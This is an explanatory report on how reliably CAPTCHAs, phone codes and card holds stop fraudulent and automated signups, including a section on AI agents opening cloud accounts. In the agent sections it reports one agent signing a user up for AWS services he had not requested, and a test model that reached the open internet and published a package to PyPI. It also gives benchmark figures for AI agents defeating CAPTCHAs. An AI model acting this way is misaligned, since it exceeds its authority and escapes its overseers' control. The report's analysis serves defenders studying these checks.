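# How reliably signup identity checks stop fraudulent and automated account creation

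## What do signup checks test, and how is their reliability measured?

A signup check is a test that an applicant must pass before an online service opens or activates an account. Common checks are the CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software), a code sent by text message, a small hold on a payment card, and a photograph of a passport or driving licence. Services use them mostly against bulk registration, in which one person or group opens many accounts, usually with software. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey of detection methods, lists manipulation of public opinion, misinformation and financial crime among the uses of fake accounts. Cloud providers rent out computers over the internet, so a fraudulent customer can also use an account to run programs and may never intend to pay the bill.

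In 2026 some cloud providers began letting AI agents open accounts. Whether a provider could be made to turn away agents that sign up on their own behalf depends first on what signup checks test and how often they give the wrong result.

### From the form to a working account

*Module 1*, a walkthrough for new customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lists the signup steps. The applicant gives an email address, enters the code sent there, sets a password, enters contact details and accepts the customer agreement. The applicant then adds a credit or debit card. AWS places a small hold on the card, and the billing address must match the one on file with the applicant's bank. Next, the applicant chooses a text message or a voice call, solves a CAPTCHA, and then receives a second code to enter. AWS says activation usually takes minutes but can take up to 24 hours, and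 it may email for more information in the meantime. It also puts some customers in India through additional verification. None of the standard steps involves an identity document.

A sequence of signup checks can establish up to five things: that a human is present, that the applicant is not an existing or banned customer using another name, that they control a phone number, that they can pay, and that they have a particular legal identity. Each common check directly tests one or two of these.

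| Check | What it tests directly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | A human is present | Who the human is, and how many accounts they have already opened |
| Code by text or call | The applicant controls a phone number | Whether they will still control it an hour later |
| Card hold | The applicant can pay, at least a small sum | Whether the card is theirs, and whether a large bill would clear |
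| Identity document with a selfie | The applicant has a particular legal identity; often also that a human is present | Whether that person will be the one using the account |
| Comparison with existing accounts | The applicant is new | Whether a fresh email address, number or card conceals an old customer |
| Code by email | None of the five, only control of an inbox | Nearly everything |

Whether an applicant is new to the service is the most important thing to test against bulk registration, and the hardest. A service can only compare the applicant's details with those it already holds, so the test works better when new details are harder to obtain. Services ask for phone numbers and cards in large part because they cost more than email addresses, which are almost free.

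In practice, an account can also have some of the five properties and lack others. *A black market for upvotes and likes*, a 2018 study of a website where freelancers do small online tasks for pay, describes a client who acquired 2,290 YouTube accounts for $251.90, or about 11 cents each. Real people had opened the accounts, so a perfect test of human presence would have let every one through. The study notes that detection methods that look for a common creator would not help either, because the accounts had none.

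AWS is also releasing a second signup route, so far to a limited number of customers, in which applicants start from an existing Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon login. The steps AWS lists include an email code and contact details, but no CAPTCHA or phone code. AWS "might request payment information", and its verification process holds one dollar for three to five days to prevent fraud. The login provider therefore does much of the checking, and the new route can be little stricter than the easiest of the four logins to obtain, unless AWS runs further checks that applicants don't see. It may well do so, since many services examine an applicant's device and network address without mentioning it on the form.

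### Two kinds of error

The false acceptance rate is the share of fraudulent applicants who pass a check, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine applicants who fail it. Neither rate means much alone, because a check that rejected everyone would have a false acceptance rate of zero.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 signups, 2% of them fraudulent, and its check stops 90% of the fraudulent applicants but also rejects 3% of the genuine ones.

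| | Rejected | Admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Genuine | 29,400 | 950,600 | 980,000 |
| All | 47,400 | 952,600 | 1,000,000 |

The check catches nine frauds in ten, yet only 38% of the people it rejects are fraudulent (18,000 of 47,400). The reason is the base rate, the share of fraud among all applicants. Genuine applicants outnumber fraudulent ones 49 to 1, so a small error rate among the many produces more rejections than a high success rate among the few. In general, if *p* is the fraudulent share of signups, *d* the share of frauds that the check stops and *r* the false rejection rate, then the fraudulent share of rejections is

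*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

With the same check, fraud would have to reach about 3.2% of signups for half of the rejections to be correct. If fraud made up 20% of signups, as it might at a service under heavy attack, 88% of the rejections would be correct. The share of correct rejections that a vendor reports therefore depends on how much fraud its customers face as well as on its product.

The table makes the check look more reliable than it is because it assumes each fraudster tries only once. Someone with a 10% chance of passing per attempt has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent, and needs about 1,000 attempts to create 100 accounts. Software makes repeated attempts easy. A service can block a device or network address after a failure, so attempts are no longer independent, but the false acceptance rate per attempt still understates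 a persistent attacker's overall success.

False rejections are often not final. AWS advises customers whose activation stalls to look for emails asking for more information, contact their bank, try another browser or write to support. These second chances help genuine applicants, but fraudulent applicants can use them too.

### The frauds that nobody counts

In the example, the service running the check sees 47,400 rejections and can estimate how many were mistakes by following up complaints and reviewing a sample. It cannot estimate the 2,000 frauds it admitted this way, because they look like customers until they misbehave, and some never visibly do. The service therefore cannot tell from the 18,000 frauds it caught whether the check stopped 90% of 20,000 or 30% of 60,000.

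The large removal totals that platforms publish are a poor measure of reliability because they do not show how many fake accounts remained. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* cites 1.3 billion fake accounts that Facebook removed in 2021, 95 million at Instagram and 20 million at Twitter. All of these had passed signup in some form. A rise from one year to the next could mean better detection or more fraud. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found that platforms had acted against only 19.7% of the fraudulent accounts that its researchers identified in a study of account sales. Accounts on sale are not a random sample of all fraudulent accounts, so this figure cannot be applied to the rest, but it shows that detection can miss most of a group that outsiders were able to find.

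Researchers make up for the missing count in three ways: they buy accounts on the market, run laboratory tests, and study what happens when a rule changes.

Buying followers or accounts gives researchers examples they know are fake. For *The Many Faces of Link Fraud* (2017), researchers opened decoy Twitter accounts under randomly generated names and bought followers for them from eight services, using two decoys per service. They could then treat every follower of a decoy as fake without relying on a detector. Similarly, an account bought from a bulk seller is a false acceptance by the platform that opened it. The purchase shows that a check can be passed, but not how often, because the buyer cannot see how many attempts failed. To measure the rate, researchers have to buy the means of passing the check and make the attempts themselves.

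In a laboratory test, experimenters assemble genuine and forged applicants and run both through the check. This is the only one of the three designs that measures both error rates directly, but its results depend on the choice of forgeries. Real attackers drop methods that fail and share those that work, so a low false acceptance rate against last year's attacks may not predict the rate against this year's. Volunteers in a study may also be more patient or better equipped than the public.

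A natural experiment uses a change that the researchers did not arrange. If one country bans a way around a check and its neighbours do not, a later difference between them is evidence of the ban's effect. Two recent bans could be studied this way, both described in the University of Cambridge's December 2025 announcement, *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. In April 2025 the United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms, equipment that runs many SIM cards at once, often to receive verification codes. Russia banned third parties from registering accounts, and by September 2025 sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, though sellers operating from Russia went on supplying numbers from other countries. The usual difficulty with this design is that fraud can move instead of stopping, and a comparison with the place it moved to will then exaggerate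 the ban's effect.

### What the price of an account measures

The account price, meaning the resale price of a ready-made account or of getting past a single check, is an indirect measure of reliability. Sellers who stay in business charge at least what they spend to get past the check, so the price is a rough upper limit on what the check costs a competent attacker. If an account sells for ten cents, its signup checks cannot add much more than ten cents to an attacker's costs, whatever their error rates in laboratory tests.

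The largest collection of such prices is the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced in *Science*. The index tracks the daily price of text-message verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge reports that over the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, compared with $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. At those prices, 10,000 verifications would cost about $49,000 in Japan and $1,000 in the United Kingdom. Whether that deters buyers depends on what the accounts are worth to them. According to *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* (Ganglani, 2026), a post on a software blog, new accounts created through AWS's second signup route come with a $100 credit, which is worth far more than another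 account for liking posts.

Prices need careful interpretation, however, because factors unrelated to the check also affect them. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-identification rules, neither of which is part of the platforms' own checks. Demand also affects prices. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, and the two apps are unlikely to have tightened their signup checks before each election.

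Quality also varies. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, purchases from one big seller worked 21% of the time and those from another more than 90%. If buyers have to pay for failures, the effective price of a working verification is the listed price divided by the success rate. At the average US price of $0.26, that is about $1.24 at the lower rate and at most $0.29 at the higher. The selection of sellers also adds uncertainty. According to the index's own description, reproduced in beSpacific's *The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index*, the team chose from the ten busiest of seventeen sellers and wanted ones that publish price and stock openly. The index can't record prices for those who sell privately or who produce accounts for their own use, as the Cambridge team suspects state actors do.

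The listed price of a finished account is also only an asking price, and the account may never sell for that amount. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) counted 25,404 social-media accounts on one marketplace with a combined asking price of $366.7 million, but only 1,590 transactions with a disclosed amount, totaling $1.16 million. Many sales happen elsewhere or in private, so the true figure is higher by an unknown amount. Buyers of finished accounts also pay for an audience and a history. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* found that 30% of the sold accounts dated from before 2020, and the price of a six-year-old account is poor evidence about the checks new applicants face today. The best price for judging a signup check is that of a fresh account or a single verification, corrected for how often the account or verification works.

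### Accounts that AI agents open

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking steps itself, such as running commands or filling in forms. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for and who is responsible for it. An agent-opened account is one where an agent carried out the signup steps, with or without the principal's permission. There are three kinds of agent-opened account, and they call for different treatment.

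Some agents create accounts with the authority of an identified user. In April 2026 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, began to let agents create accounts, start paid subscriptions and buy domain names for their users. The payment company Stripe vouches for the user. InfoQ (2026) lists what a human still has to do: log in to Stripe, accept the terms of service, set up billing and decide which code changes to merge. AWS went further in November. Ganglani describes a demonstration by an AWS employee in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, opened a new AWS account from a single prompt and received temporary credentials. Ganglani reports that customers don't need a card until they upgrade to a paid plan, but AWS reserves the right on its own page to ask for payment details at signup. Liability is clearer, because AWS's *Connect an AI coding tool* makes customers responsible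 for the charges and for any actions the tool takes on their behalf in their projects. AWS plainly wants this business. In *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift* (Furrier, 2026), its chief executive said that "agents are customers".

In other cases the agent has an identified principal but opens an account outside that person's instructions. Smith (2026), in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*, describes how Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his machine. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he had not requested. It may have done this within an existing account, so the case shows an agent exceeding its instructions but not necessarily creating a new account. If the agent had done the same at a signup page, Posta would have had an account, and possibly a bill, that he did not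 know about.

The remaining kind has no accountable principal, or none that the service could find, though this need not involve deception. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, describe how an agent can put a program online with no signup and no human involved. Cloudflare deletes the account after 60 minutes unless a person claims it. *Agent Registration*, documentation from the login software company WorkOS, describes an anonymous registration that creates an identity with no user attached, though a user can claim it later. Somebody presumably started the agent in each case, but the service does not know who. An agent that signed up with invented details would belong here too, but the service would wrongly believe it had a principal to hold to account.

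The five properties do not separate these kinds well. An agent with access to its user's phone, card and email can present the same evidence whether or not the user asked for the account, and an agent with a rented number and somebody else's card can present evidence of the same form. A CAPTCHA that worked perfectly would stop all three, including the customers AWS and Cloudflare are trying to attract. To tell them apart, a service would need evidence of who the principal is and whether they approved this account. Some new protocols are designed to provide this evidence. In WorkOS's *auth.md*, the agent's provider can issue a statement identifying the user, which the service accepts in place of the usual form. Without one, the service falls back on a one-time code.

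## Do CAPTCHAs still keep automated signups out?

CAPTCHAs no longer keep out an attacker who is willing to spend a little money. Paid workers could solve the common kinds by 2010, and software now solves several of them about as often as people do. Some recently designed puzzles still defeated the AI models of early 2026, but their designers had kept only puzzles that one such model mostly failed. The remaining argument for CAPTCHAs is that they make bulk registration more expensive and help a service decide which applicants to examine. The strength of that argument depends on how much expense they add and how much they burden everyone else.

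### How the main kinds work

*Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original premise as economic: give each signup a task that takes a person little effort but software a lot of resources, so that anyone registering accounts at machine speed has to spend those resources. Designers have had to change the task whenever software became able to do it easily.

The first CAPTCHAs used distorted text. The service generates a random string, warps the letters, adds lines or noise, and compares what the visitor types with the original. In image selection, the visitor sees a grid of photographs and selects every square that contains, for example, a bus. In interactive puzzles, the visitor slides a piece into a gap, turns an object upright or plays a short game, and the service can check the timing of the movement as well as where the piece ends up.

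Invisible scoring checks visitors without giving them a task. A script on the page records pointer movement, click timing and browser type, and the service uses these signals to estimate how likely the visitor is to be software. Low-risk visitors go straight through, and the rest get a puzzle or are refused. The version of Google's reCAPTCHA with an "I'm not a robot" checkbox combines scoring with image selection, showing photographs to only some of the visitors who tick the box.

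reCAPTCHA dominates. When Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, inspected 200 popular websites, they found it on 68. Sliders and distorted text appeared on 14 each and games on nine. Another 12 sites mentioned a CAPTCHA in the page's code without displaying one.

Device attestation replaces the puzzle with a signed message from the visitor's phone or computer. A chip in the device holds a secret key that the owner cannot extract. When a website requests proof, the chip uses this key to sign a message confirming that the visitor is using a genuine, unmodified device, and the manufacturer or another trusted company vouches for the signature. That company can also issue an anonymous token, which lets the website confirm that the device is real without identifying it.

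Attestation doesn't show who is using the device. An AI agent working in a browser on its user's laptop could present the same token as the user. Attestation is more useful for limiting how many accounts one person can create. If each device gets only a few tokens a day, somebody who wants 10,000 accounts needs many devices or many days. But people with old or unusual hardware may have no token to present. Browser makers are looking for replacements for the CAPTCHA, though these need not rely on hardware. According to TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic*, Cloudflare is developing a protocol for this purpose with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, and the group plans to submit it for standardisation.

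### The market for human answers

CAPTCHA-solving services return answers for a fee, using paid workers, software or both. In the classic study of these services, *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) collected thousands of puzzles from reCAPTCHA and 25 popular websites. From September 2009 to February 2010, they sent one puzzle every five minutes to each of eight services.

The eight CAPTCHA-solving services charged $1 to $20 per 1,000 answers. The median answer took 14 seconds, and three quarters arrived within 20 seconds, well under most websites' time limits. At seven of the services, 86% to 89% of answers were correct. The researchers had no answer key, so they treated the services' most common answer as the right one. A manual check of about 1,000 puzzles found that this method had an error rate of just over 8%.

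Motoyama and colleagues also signed up as workers on two of the services' job sites and looked at old job advertisements. Pay had fallen from as much as $10 per 1,000 puzzles in 2007 to a common rate of $0.75 in 2010, as recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. The largest service had enough workers to solve between 27 and 41 puzzles per second for the researchers without signs of strain.

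These workers adapted quickly to new puzzles. In December 2009, Microsoft deployed a CAPTCHA that asks visitors to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs. About five weeks later, one service began offering to solve it for $4 per 1,000, twice its usual price. The service answered 46.5% correctly, with a median time of 39 seconds.

At the time, hiring people to solve CAPTCHAs worked better than using software. A program written to read reCAPTCHA's distorted words was right 30% of the time on an early version and 18% on a later one, while people were right 75% to 90% of the time. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that the owner of a solver with 30% accuracy that cost $10,000 to write would have to use it more than 65 million times before it became cheaper than hiring people at 50 cents per 1,000 CAPTCHAs. Websites could change the puzzle long before then. The owner of one solving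 service told the researchers that automated solving was "a big waste of time".

The calculation depended on a developer having to write a new program for each puzzle, which is no longer necessary, so the 2010 prices are a poor guide to what an attacker pays today. Where free software can solve a puzzle, an attacker needs to pay no more than the cost of running it. Attackers need to pay human solvers' rates only for puzzles that software cannot yet solve.

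### People against software before AI agents

Searles and colleagues paid 1,400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to solve a total of 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds they had found in use. They compared the results with those of the best published attacks.

| CAPTCHA | People, seconds | People, accuracy | Software, seconds | Software, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
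| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | no data | 5.3 | 96% |
| Arkose games | 18–42 | no data | no data | no data |

In these figures, software was at least as accurate as people wherever both had a score, but the comparison is less exact than the table makes it look. The software figures come from separate papers, some of them several years older, and providers may have changed their puzzles in between. The human score for distorted text measures how often participants agreed with one another. Average agreement was 65% when capital letters had to match and 85% when they did not, so capitalization accounts for part of the apparent human weakness.

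In the checkbox row, the human figures of 71% and 85% match the shares of participants who passed on the click alone under the strict and lenient settings. They seem to reflect how Google scored real people more than how well those people performed. If so, Google's scoring sent 29% of real participants to a puzzle under the strict setting and 15% under the lenient one.

Before general-purpose AI agents arrived, software already did about as well as people on the most widely used image puzzle, at 85% against 81%. But each of these attacks used a tool built for one kind of CAPTCHA. Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026) note in *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* that such tools need substantial retraining or redesign to handle a new kind. Providers could therefore still respond by changing the puzzle.

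### AI models and browser agents

A multimodal model accepts images as well as text. A browser agent connects such a model to a web browser. The agent's software sends the model a screenshot, carries out the click, drag or keystroke the model outputs, and repeats this until the task is finished. The agent can attempt a CAPTCHA even if nobody has written a solver for it.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the first broad test of such agents, *Open CaptchaWorld*. They made 225 puzzles of 20 kinds in the style of commercial CAPTCHAs, leaving out distorted text and simple image classification because existing software could already handle them. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, running OpenAI's o3, solved 40%, and agents running eight other models solved between 5% and 25%. Each agent tried each kind of puzzle only once, so the scores are coarse.

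Nine months later, a team with some of the same members (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved every puzzle of one older kind, which asks the visitor to select an animal. The models solved 80% to 90% of another kind, which asks the visitor to swap two cells to complete a row. The team then designed 27 new kinds and tested people and agents on them.

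Three other tests from 2026 used different material. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 puzzles of seven kinds and compared general-purpose models with open models they had trained on CAPTCHAs. *HLL* (2026) covers ten families of tasks, from copying text to clicking icons in order. *Robot Visions* (2026) tests a solver built from free models, with no further training, in 500 real reCAPTCHA sessions.

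| Test | Puzzles | Solver | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 2025 | 20 interactive kinds | People | 93.3% |
| | | o3 | 40.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 27 new kinds | People | 98.8% |
| | | GPT-5.2 | 5.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 7 generated kinds | Gemini 3 Flash | 59.9% |
| | | Open model trained on CAPTCHAs | 84.2% |
| *HLL*, 2026 | 10 task families | Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% |
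| *Robot Visions*, 2026 | reCAPTCHA images | Free models, combined | 92.6% of sessions |

The type of puzzle seems to matter more in these results than the strength of the model. Free models that anyone can run at home got the highest score, while one of the strongest models then on sale got the lowest. The reCAPTCHA result matters most for keeping out automated signups because reCAPTCHA is the CAPTCHA an applicant is most likely to meet.

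It also shows that retries help an attacker. The free models solved only 58.0% of the puzzles with separate photographs and 43.5% of those that cut one photograph into a grid, both well below the 81% people scored in the earlier study. Yet they got through 92.6% of sessions. With a 58% chance of solving each puzzle, at least one of three independent tries would succeed about 93% of the time. Allowing retries, as services more or less have to, therefore removes most of the advantage that people still have on a single puzzle.

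The 5.9% partly reflects how the puzzles were selected. Liu and colleagues kept a new kind of puzzle only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a pilot batch and people solved more than 90%. This made a large gap almost certain for that model and likely for similar ones. The failures still indicate what agents find difficult. Many of the puzzles depend on movement over time, remembering an earlier state or dragging something to an exact spot. In one jigsaw, the agent scrolled around and pressed the submit button without ever dragging the piece. Giving Gemini 3 Flash a larger reasoning budget raised its score only from 0.6% to 3.2%, which suggests that handling the page was a bigger obstacle than working out the answer.

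Training can remove that kind of weakness. Chen and colleagues raised an open model's success rate on their puzzles from 39.3% to 84.2% by training it on about 160,000 recorded solutions and corrected mistakes, along with general practice at using screens. The skill carried over only partly to 26 kinds of puzzle from real providers, none of which the model had trained on. It averaged about 43% on these, with 74% on reCAPTCHA, 63% on hCaptcha and 0% on one board-game puzzle.

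Newer general-purpose models may have closed some of the gap. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码* that OpenAI's GPT-6 completed all 48 levels of a web game that parodies CAPTCHAs, including drawing a perfect circle and parking a car. No website uses the game to screen visitors, and one completed run is weak evidence of reliability, but the game does require the precise movement that earlier agents were bad at.

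However, a CAPTCHA gave an AI model great difficulty in an incident that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. During a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model reached the open internet and tried to open an account at PyPI, the public index of Python software. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA*, reports that the CAPTCHA took up hundreds of pages of the 1,022-page transcript. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of the model going over the same images until the challenge expired. The model did eventually upload its package, so the CAPTCHA did not stop it.

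One model's failure to solve a puzzle is weak evidence that the puzzle is safe, because an attacker can use whichever tool works. Pogorelec (2026), in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, describes an experiment at Bern University of Applied Sciences with ten puzzles that ask the visitor to rotate part of a picture into place. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and got seven right, while GPT-4o and Grok got one each. A short script using techniques that long predate modern AI solved all ten, in 0.006 seconds each. Benchmarks that test only general-purpose models will understate what an attacker can do.

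Repeatedly altering the pictures is also less useful to a provider than it was in 2010. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, paired a fast image detector with a slower general model whose answers were used to train the detector. Changes aimed at the detector could reduce its accuracy to zero, but the general model could still solve the altered pictures, and its answers were used to retrain the detector. In a simulated year with new changes every month, the pair recovered each time. Inventing a different kind of task, as Liu and colleagues did, is a stronger response, but it takes more work and people have to learn the new task.

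### Is it enough to raise the cost?

Motoyama and colleagues argued that CAPTCHAs were still useful despite solving services, because the price of a solution reduces an attacker's profit on each account and drives away anyone whose profit is smaller than that price. In their example, a spammer who earns $0.00001 per message and pays $1 per 1,000 solutions must send 100 messages from a new email account to recover the price of its CAPTCHA. If the provider closes the account before then, the spammer loses money.

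The argument is sound, and it shows that a CAPTCHA gives little protection to anything valuable. A solution costs a tenth of a cent. The average text-message verification for the United States costs $0.26, or 260 times as much, and the $100 credit that comes with some new AWS accounts would pay for 100,000 solutions. At that price, a CAPTCHA can protect a blog's comment section, but it adds almost nothing to the cost of attacking a cloud provider.

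Harder puzzles could make automated signups more expensive, because an attacker who uses a model also pays for its failed attempts. Liu and colleagues emphasise that running GPT-5.2 on their puzzles cost about $3,122, and that models with heavy reasoning could take between 16 and 77 minutes per puzzle. But Gemini 3 Flash completed the test for $6.50, with a success rate of 3.2%. If that run covered all 519 puzzles in the main set, it cost about 40 cents per solved puzzle, which is enough to deter some bulk registration.

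Attackers can pay people to solve CAPTCHAs instead of using a model. People solved the new puzzles in 31 seconds on average, and in 2010 a puzzle that took workers 39 seconds cost 0.4 cents. Even if labour now cost ten times as much, the price would be four cents. If a CAPTCHA blocked all software, attackers would go back to paid workers, whom it cannot block because they are human.

CAPTCHAs can also help sites detect attacks. A sudden change in the share of visitors who pass suggests that someone has started using a new solver, and Motoyama and colleagues reported that attentive sites responded by changing the puzzle. Many forums also blocked a network address after five to seven failures, which hurts weak solvers much more than strong ones. If attempts are independent and a site blocks an address after five failures, a solver that succeeds 5.9% of the time would get through from about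 a quarter of its addresses, compared with nearly 99% for one that succeeds 58% of the time.

Unlike a puzzle, invisible scoring can detect software by how it behaves in the browser, even when a human worker supplies the answer. It is hard to establish how often this works. *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports a test in which six detection tools missed at least 85% of agents made to look like people. Resemble AI, which ran the test, was promoting a rival product that it said caught at least 98.8%. It did not report the sample size or how often any of the tools mistook people for agents.

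Without that second rate, the 98.8% is a poor guide to how the product would perform at a signup page, where the genuine people it flagged by mistake could outnumber the agents it caught. Some sites cannot collect the signals at all. Pogorelec points out that the puzzles in the Bern experiment come from sites whose visitors switch off scripts to avoid tracking. Even if the product correctly identified a visitor as software, a cloud provider would still not know whether the software was working for a fraudster or was a customer's authorised agent.

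These checks take up genuine applicants' time. In the earlier example of a million signups, 980,000 were genuine. If each of them had to solve a reCAPTCHA image puzzle, at 15 to 26 seconds each, they would spend between 4,100 and 7,100 hours in total. The 20,000 fraudulent applicants could buy their answers for about $20 at the lowest 2010 price. Scoring reduces the total time by sparing most people the puzzle, but genuine applicants who still get one have to spend time on a puzzle that fraudulent applicants can pay someone else to solve.

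Tests that ask people only to solve CAPTCHAs probably understate the burden. In their main study, Searles and colleagues had half the participants fill in account-creation forms without knowing that CAPTCHAs were the subject, and this group took 26.7% longer on average to solve them. In a follow-up, 174 of 574 people gave up before the end, and those filling in forms were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had agreed to solve puzzles. A website should not expect to lose 30% of its signups, because real applicants want the account and face one or two CAPTCHAs rather than the study's ten. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 people using reCAPTCHA on real accounts, also found that solving times differed between account creation and password recovery. It concluded that this type of CAPTCHA should be retired.

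Older people take longer to solve CAPTCHAs. Searles and colleagues found that solving time rose by about 0.09 seconds per year of age, or some 3.6 seconds between the ages of 30 and 70. Blind people cannot solve a visual puzzle and need an alternative, usually a recording of spoken characters. An earlier study that Searles and colleagues cite found that these recordings took 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 for distorted text, but its participants were general online workers, so the figure does not show how blind users fare. Searles and colleagues did not test audio puzzles because they found none while inspecting the 200 websites.

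The puzzles that best resist software could make this worse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may burden disabled people disproportionately, and their own puzzles require people to see motion and depth and to place objects precisely. Someone with low vision or a tremor may fail for the same reasons as the agents. A service can offer those applicants a different check, but that check also has to keep software out.

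## How much does phone verification add?

Phone verification adds more to the cost of a fraudulent account than a CAPTCHA does, usually between a few cents and five dollars. That may deter spammers, but it is far too little to protect a cloud account that comes with $100 of credit. The price varies by a factor of about 60 between countries and nearly 40 between platforms, partly because of factors that governments, carriers and platforms can change.

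### What a correct code proves

The applicant enters a phone number in the signup form. The service generates a short random code, stores it with an expiry time and passes a text containing the code to a bulk texting company. That company sends the text to the phone carrier, sometimes through resellers, and the carrier holds it until delivery is possible. The applicant then enters the code in the form. If the code matches and has not expired, the service records the number as verified and may also check how many accounts already use it.

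A correct code shows that the applicant could obtain a message sent to that number while the code was valid. It doesn't show that the applicant owns the phone, or even that there is a phone. It also doesn't show that the applicant is human, because software can copy a code at least as easily as a person can. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* gives testing for a human as the original purpose of phone verification.

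Entering the correct code doesn't prove that someone controls a phone number if the code is easy to guess. *Sending out an SMS* (Reaves, Scaife and colleagues, 2016) examined nearly 36,000 codes from 25 services. Until WeChat changed its method in April 2015, its four-digit codes followed a pattern that allowed only 625 values instead of 10,000. About two thirds of the sets of codes failed a test of uniform randomness, but that figure overstates the problem. Some services only avoided codes beginning with zero, and Google's codes seem to have failed because Google resent the same code when a user asked for another.

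Services expected phone numbers to be scarce because getting one used to require a SIM card (the chip that ties a phone to a subscriber), a handset and a payment to a carrier. Most people had one or two numbers, and getting a hundred would have been expensive. A service that allowed one account per number would therefore have come close to allowing one account per person.

Phone codes are much better at protecting existing accounts than at stopping fraudulent signups. The security company Duo reports that in a Google study of more than 1.2 million accounts, a code sent to the owner's recovery number helped block 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. These percentages don't apply to signup, where a fraudster can use any number the service accepts and doesn't need to get a code sent to someone else.

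### Mobile numbers and internet numbers

A mobile number normally comes with a SIM card, but an internet-telephony (VoIP) number is an entry in a company's database, and the company can deliver its messages to an app or web page without a mobile network. Businesses have good reasons to want many such numbers, and providers sell them by the thousand. Anton Dek, one of the leaders of the Cambridge price index, told the University of Cambridge that they are cheap but often carry data identifying the provider, and that many platforms have learned to block them. A number on an ordinary carrier's SIM card is much harder to tell from a genuine customer's.

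A service can run a carrier lookup to tell the two apart before it sends the code. It submits the number to a database, which returns the country, carrier and line type. Reaves and colleagues paid half a cent per lookup. They found that the database mislabelled a large internet-telephony carrier as mobile and labelled three other carriers as landline companies when they were probably mobile.

They considered lookups too expensive for all but the largest organisations. That is hard to accept for a cloud provider, since a million lookups at half a cent each cost $5,000, the same as 50 AWS signup credits. The lookups' mistakes matter more than their price, because a service that trusted the label would have accepted the kind of numbers it was paying to detect.

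### Google's purchases from account sellers

The most detailed study of phone verification at signup is *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (2014). Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues tracked prices at 14 sellers of phone-verified Google accounts and bought 2,217 accounts from seven of them. Several of the researchers worked at Google, so they could also study 300,000 phone-verified accounts that the company had disabled for abuse. They used the purchased accounts to check that this sample resembled the accounts on sale.

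All of the purchased Google accounts worked on delivery, which took one or two days. They cost $85 to $500 per 1,000. Yahoo accounts without a verified number cost $8 per 1,000, and accounts at the Russian provider Mail.ru cost $5, so the phone check seems to have multiplied the price by 10 to 100. Some of that gap may reflect stronger demand for Google accounts. CAPTCHAs can't explain much of it, because paid workers solved 1,000 of them for 70 cents.

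Google disabled 68% of the purchased accounts within a month. A buyer who needed 1,000 accounts to last that long would have had to buy about 3,100, which roughly triples the price per surviving account. But that extra cost comes from detection after signup, and a buyer who needed the accounts for only a day would not have paid it.

The disabled accounts used numbers from more than 1,000 carriers. American numbers made up 27%, Indian numbers 22% and Indonesian numbers 12%. One American internet-telephony carrier supplied about a fifth of the total, and its share became much larger once sellers discovered free services that gave out its numbers and required little more than solving a CAPTCHA. From October to January, this method accounted for 60% to 80% of the phone-verified accounts Google disabled. Market prices fell by 30% to 40% over the same period, though sellers charging more than $150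 per 1,000 accounts kept their prices steady.

Blocking every heavily abused carrier would have made Google turn away many genuine users. Only 41% of the accounts verified through the worst internet-telephony carrier belonged to good users. At seven other heavily abused carriers, mostly ordinary mobile companies in India, Indonesia and Nigeria, 91% to 99% did. Blocking a carrier where 98% of accounts belong to good users would refuse 49 genuine applicants for every abusive one.

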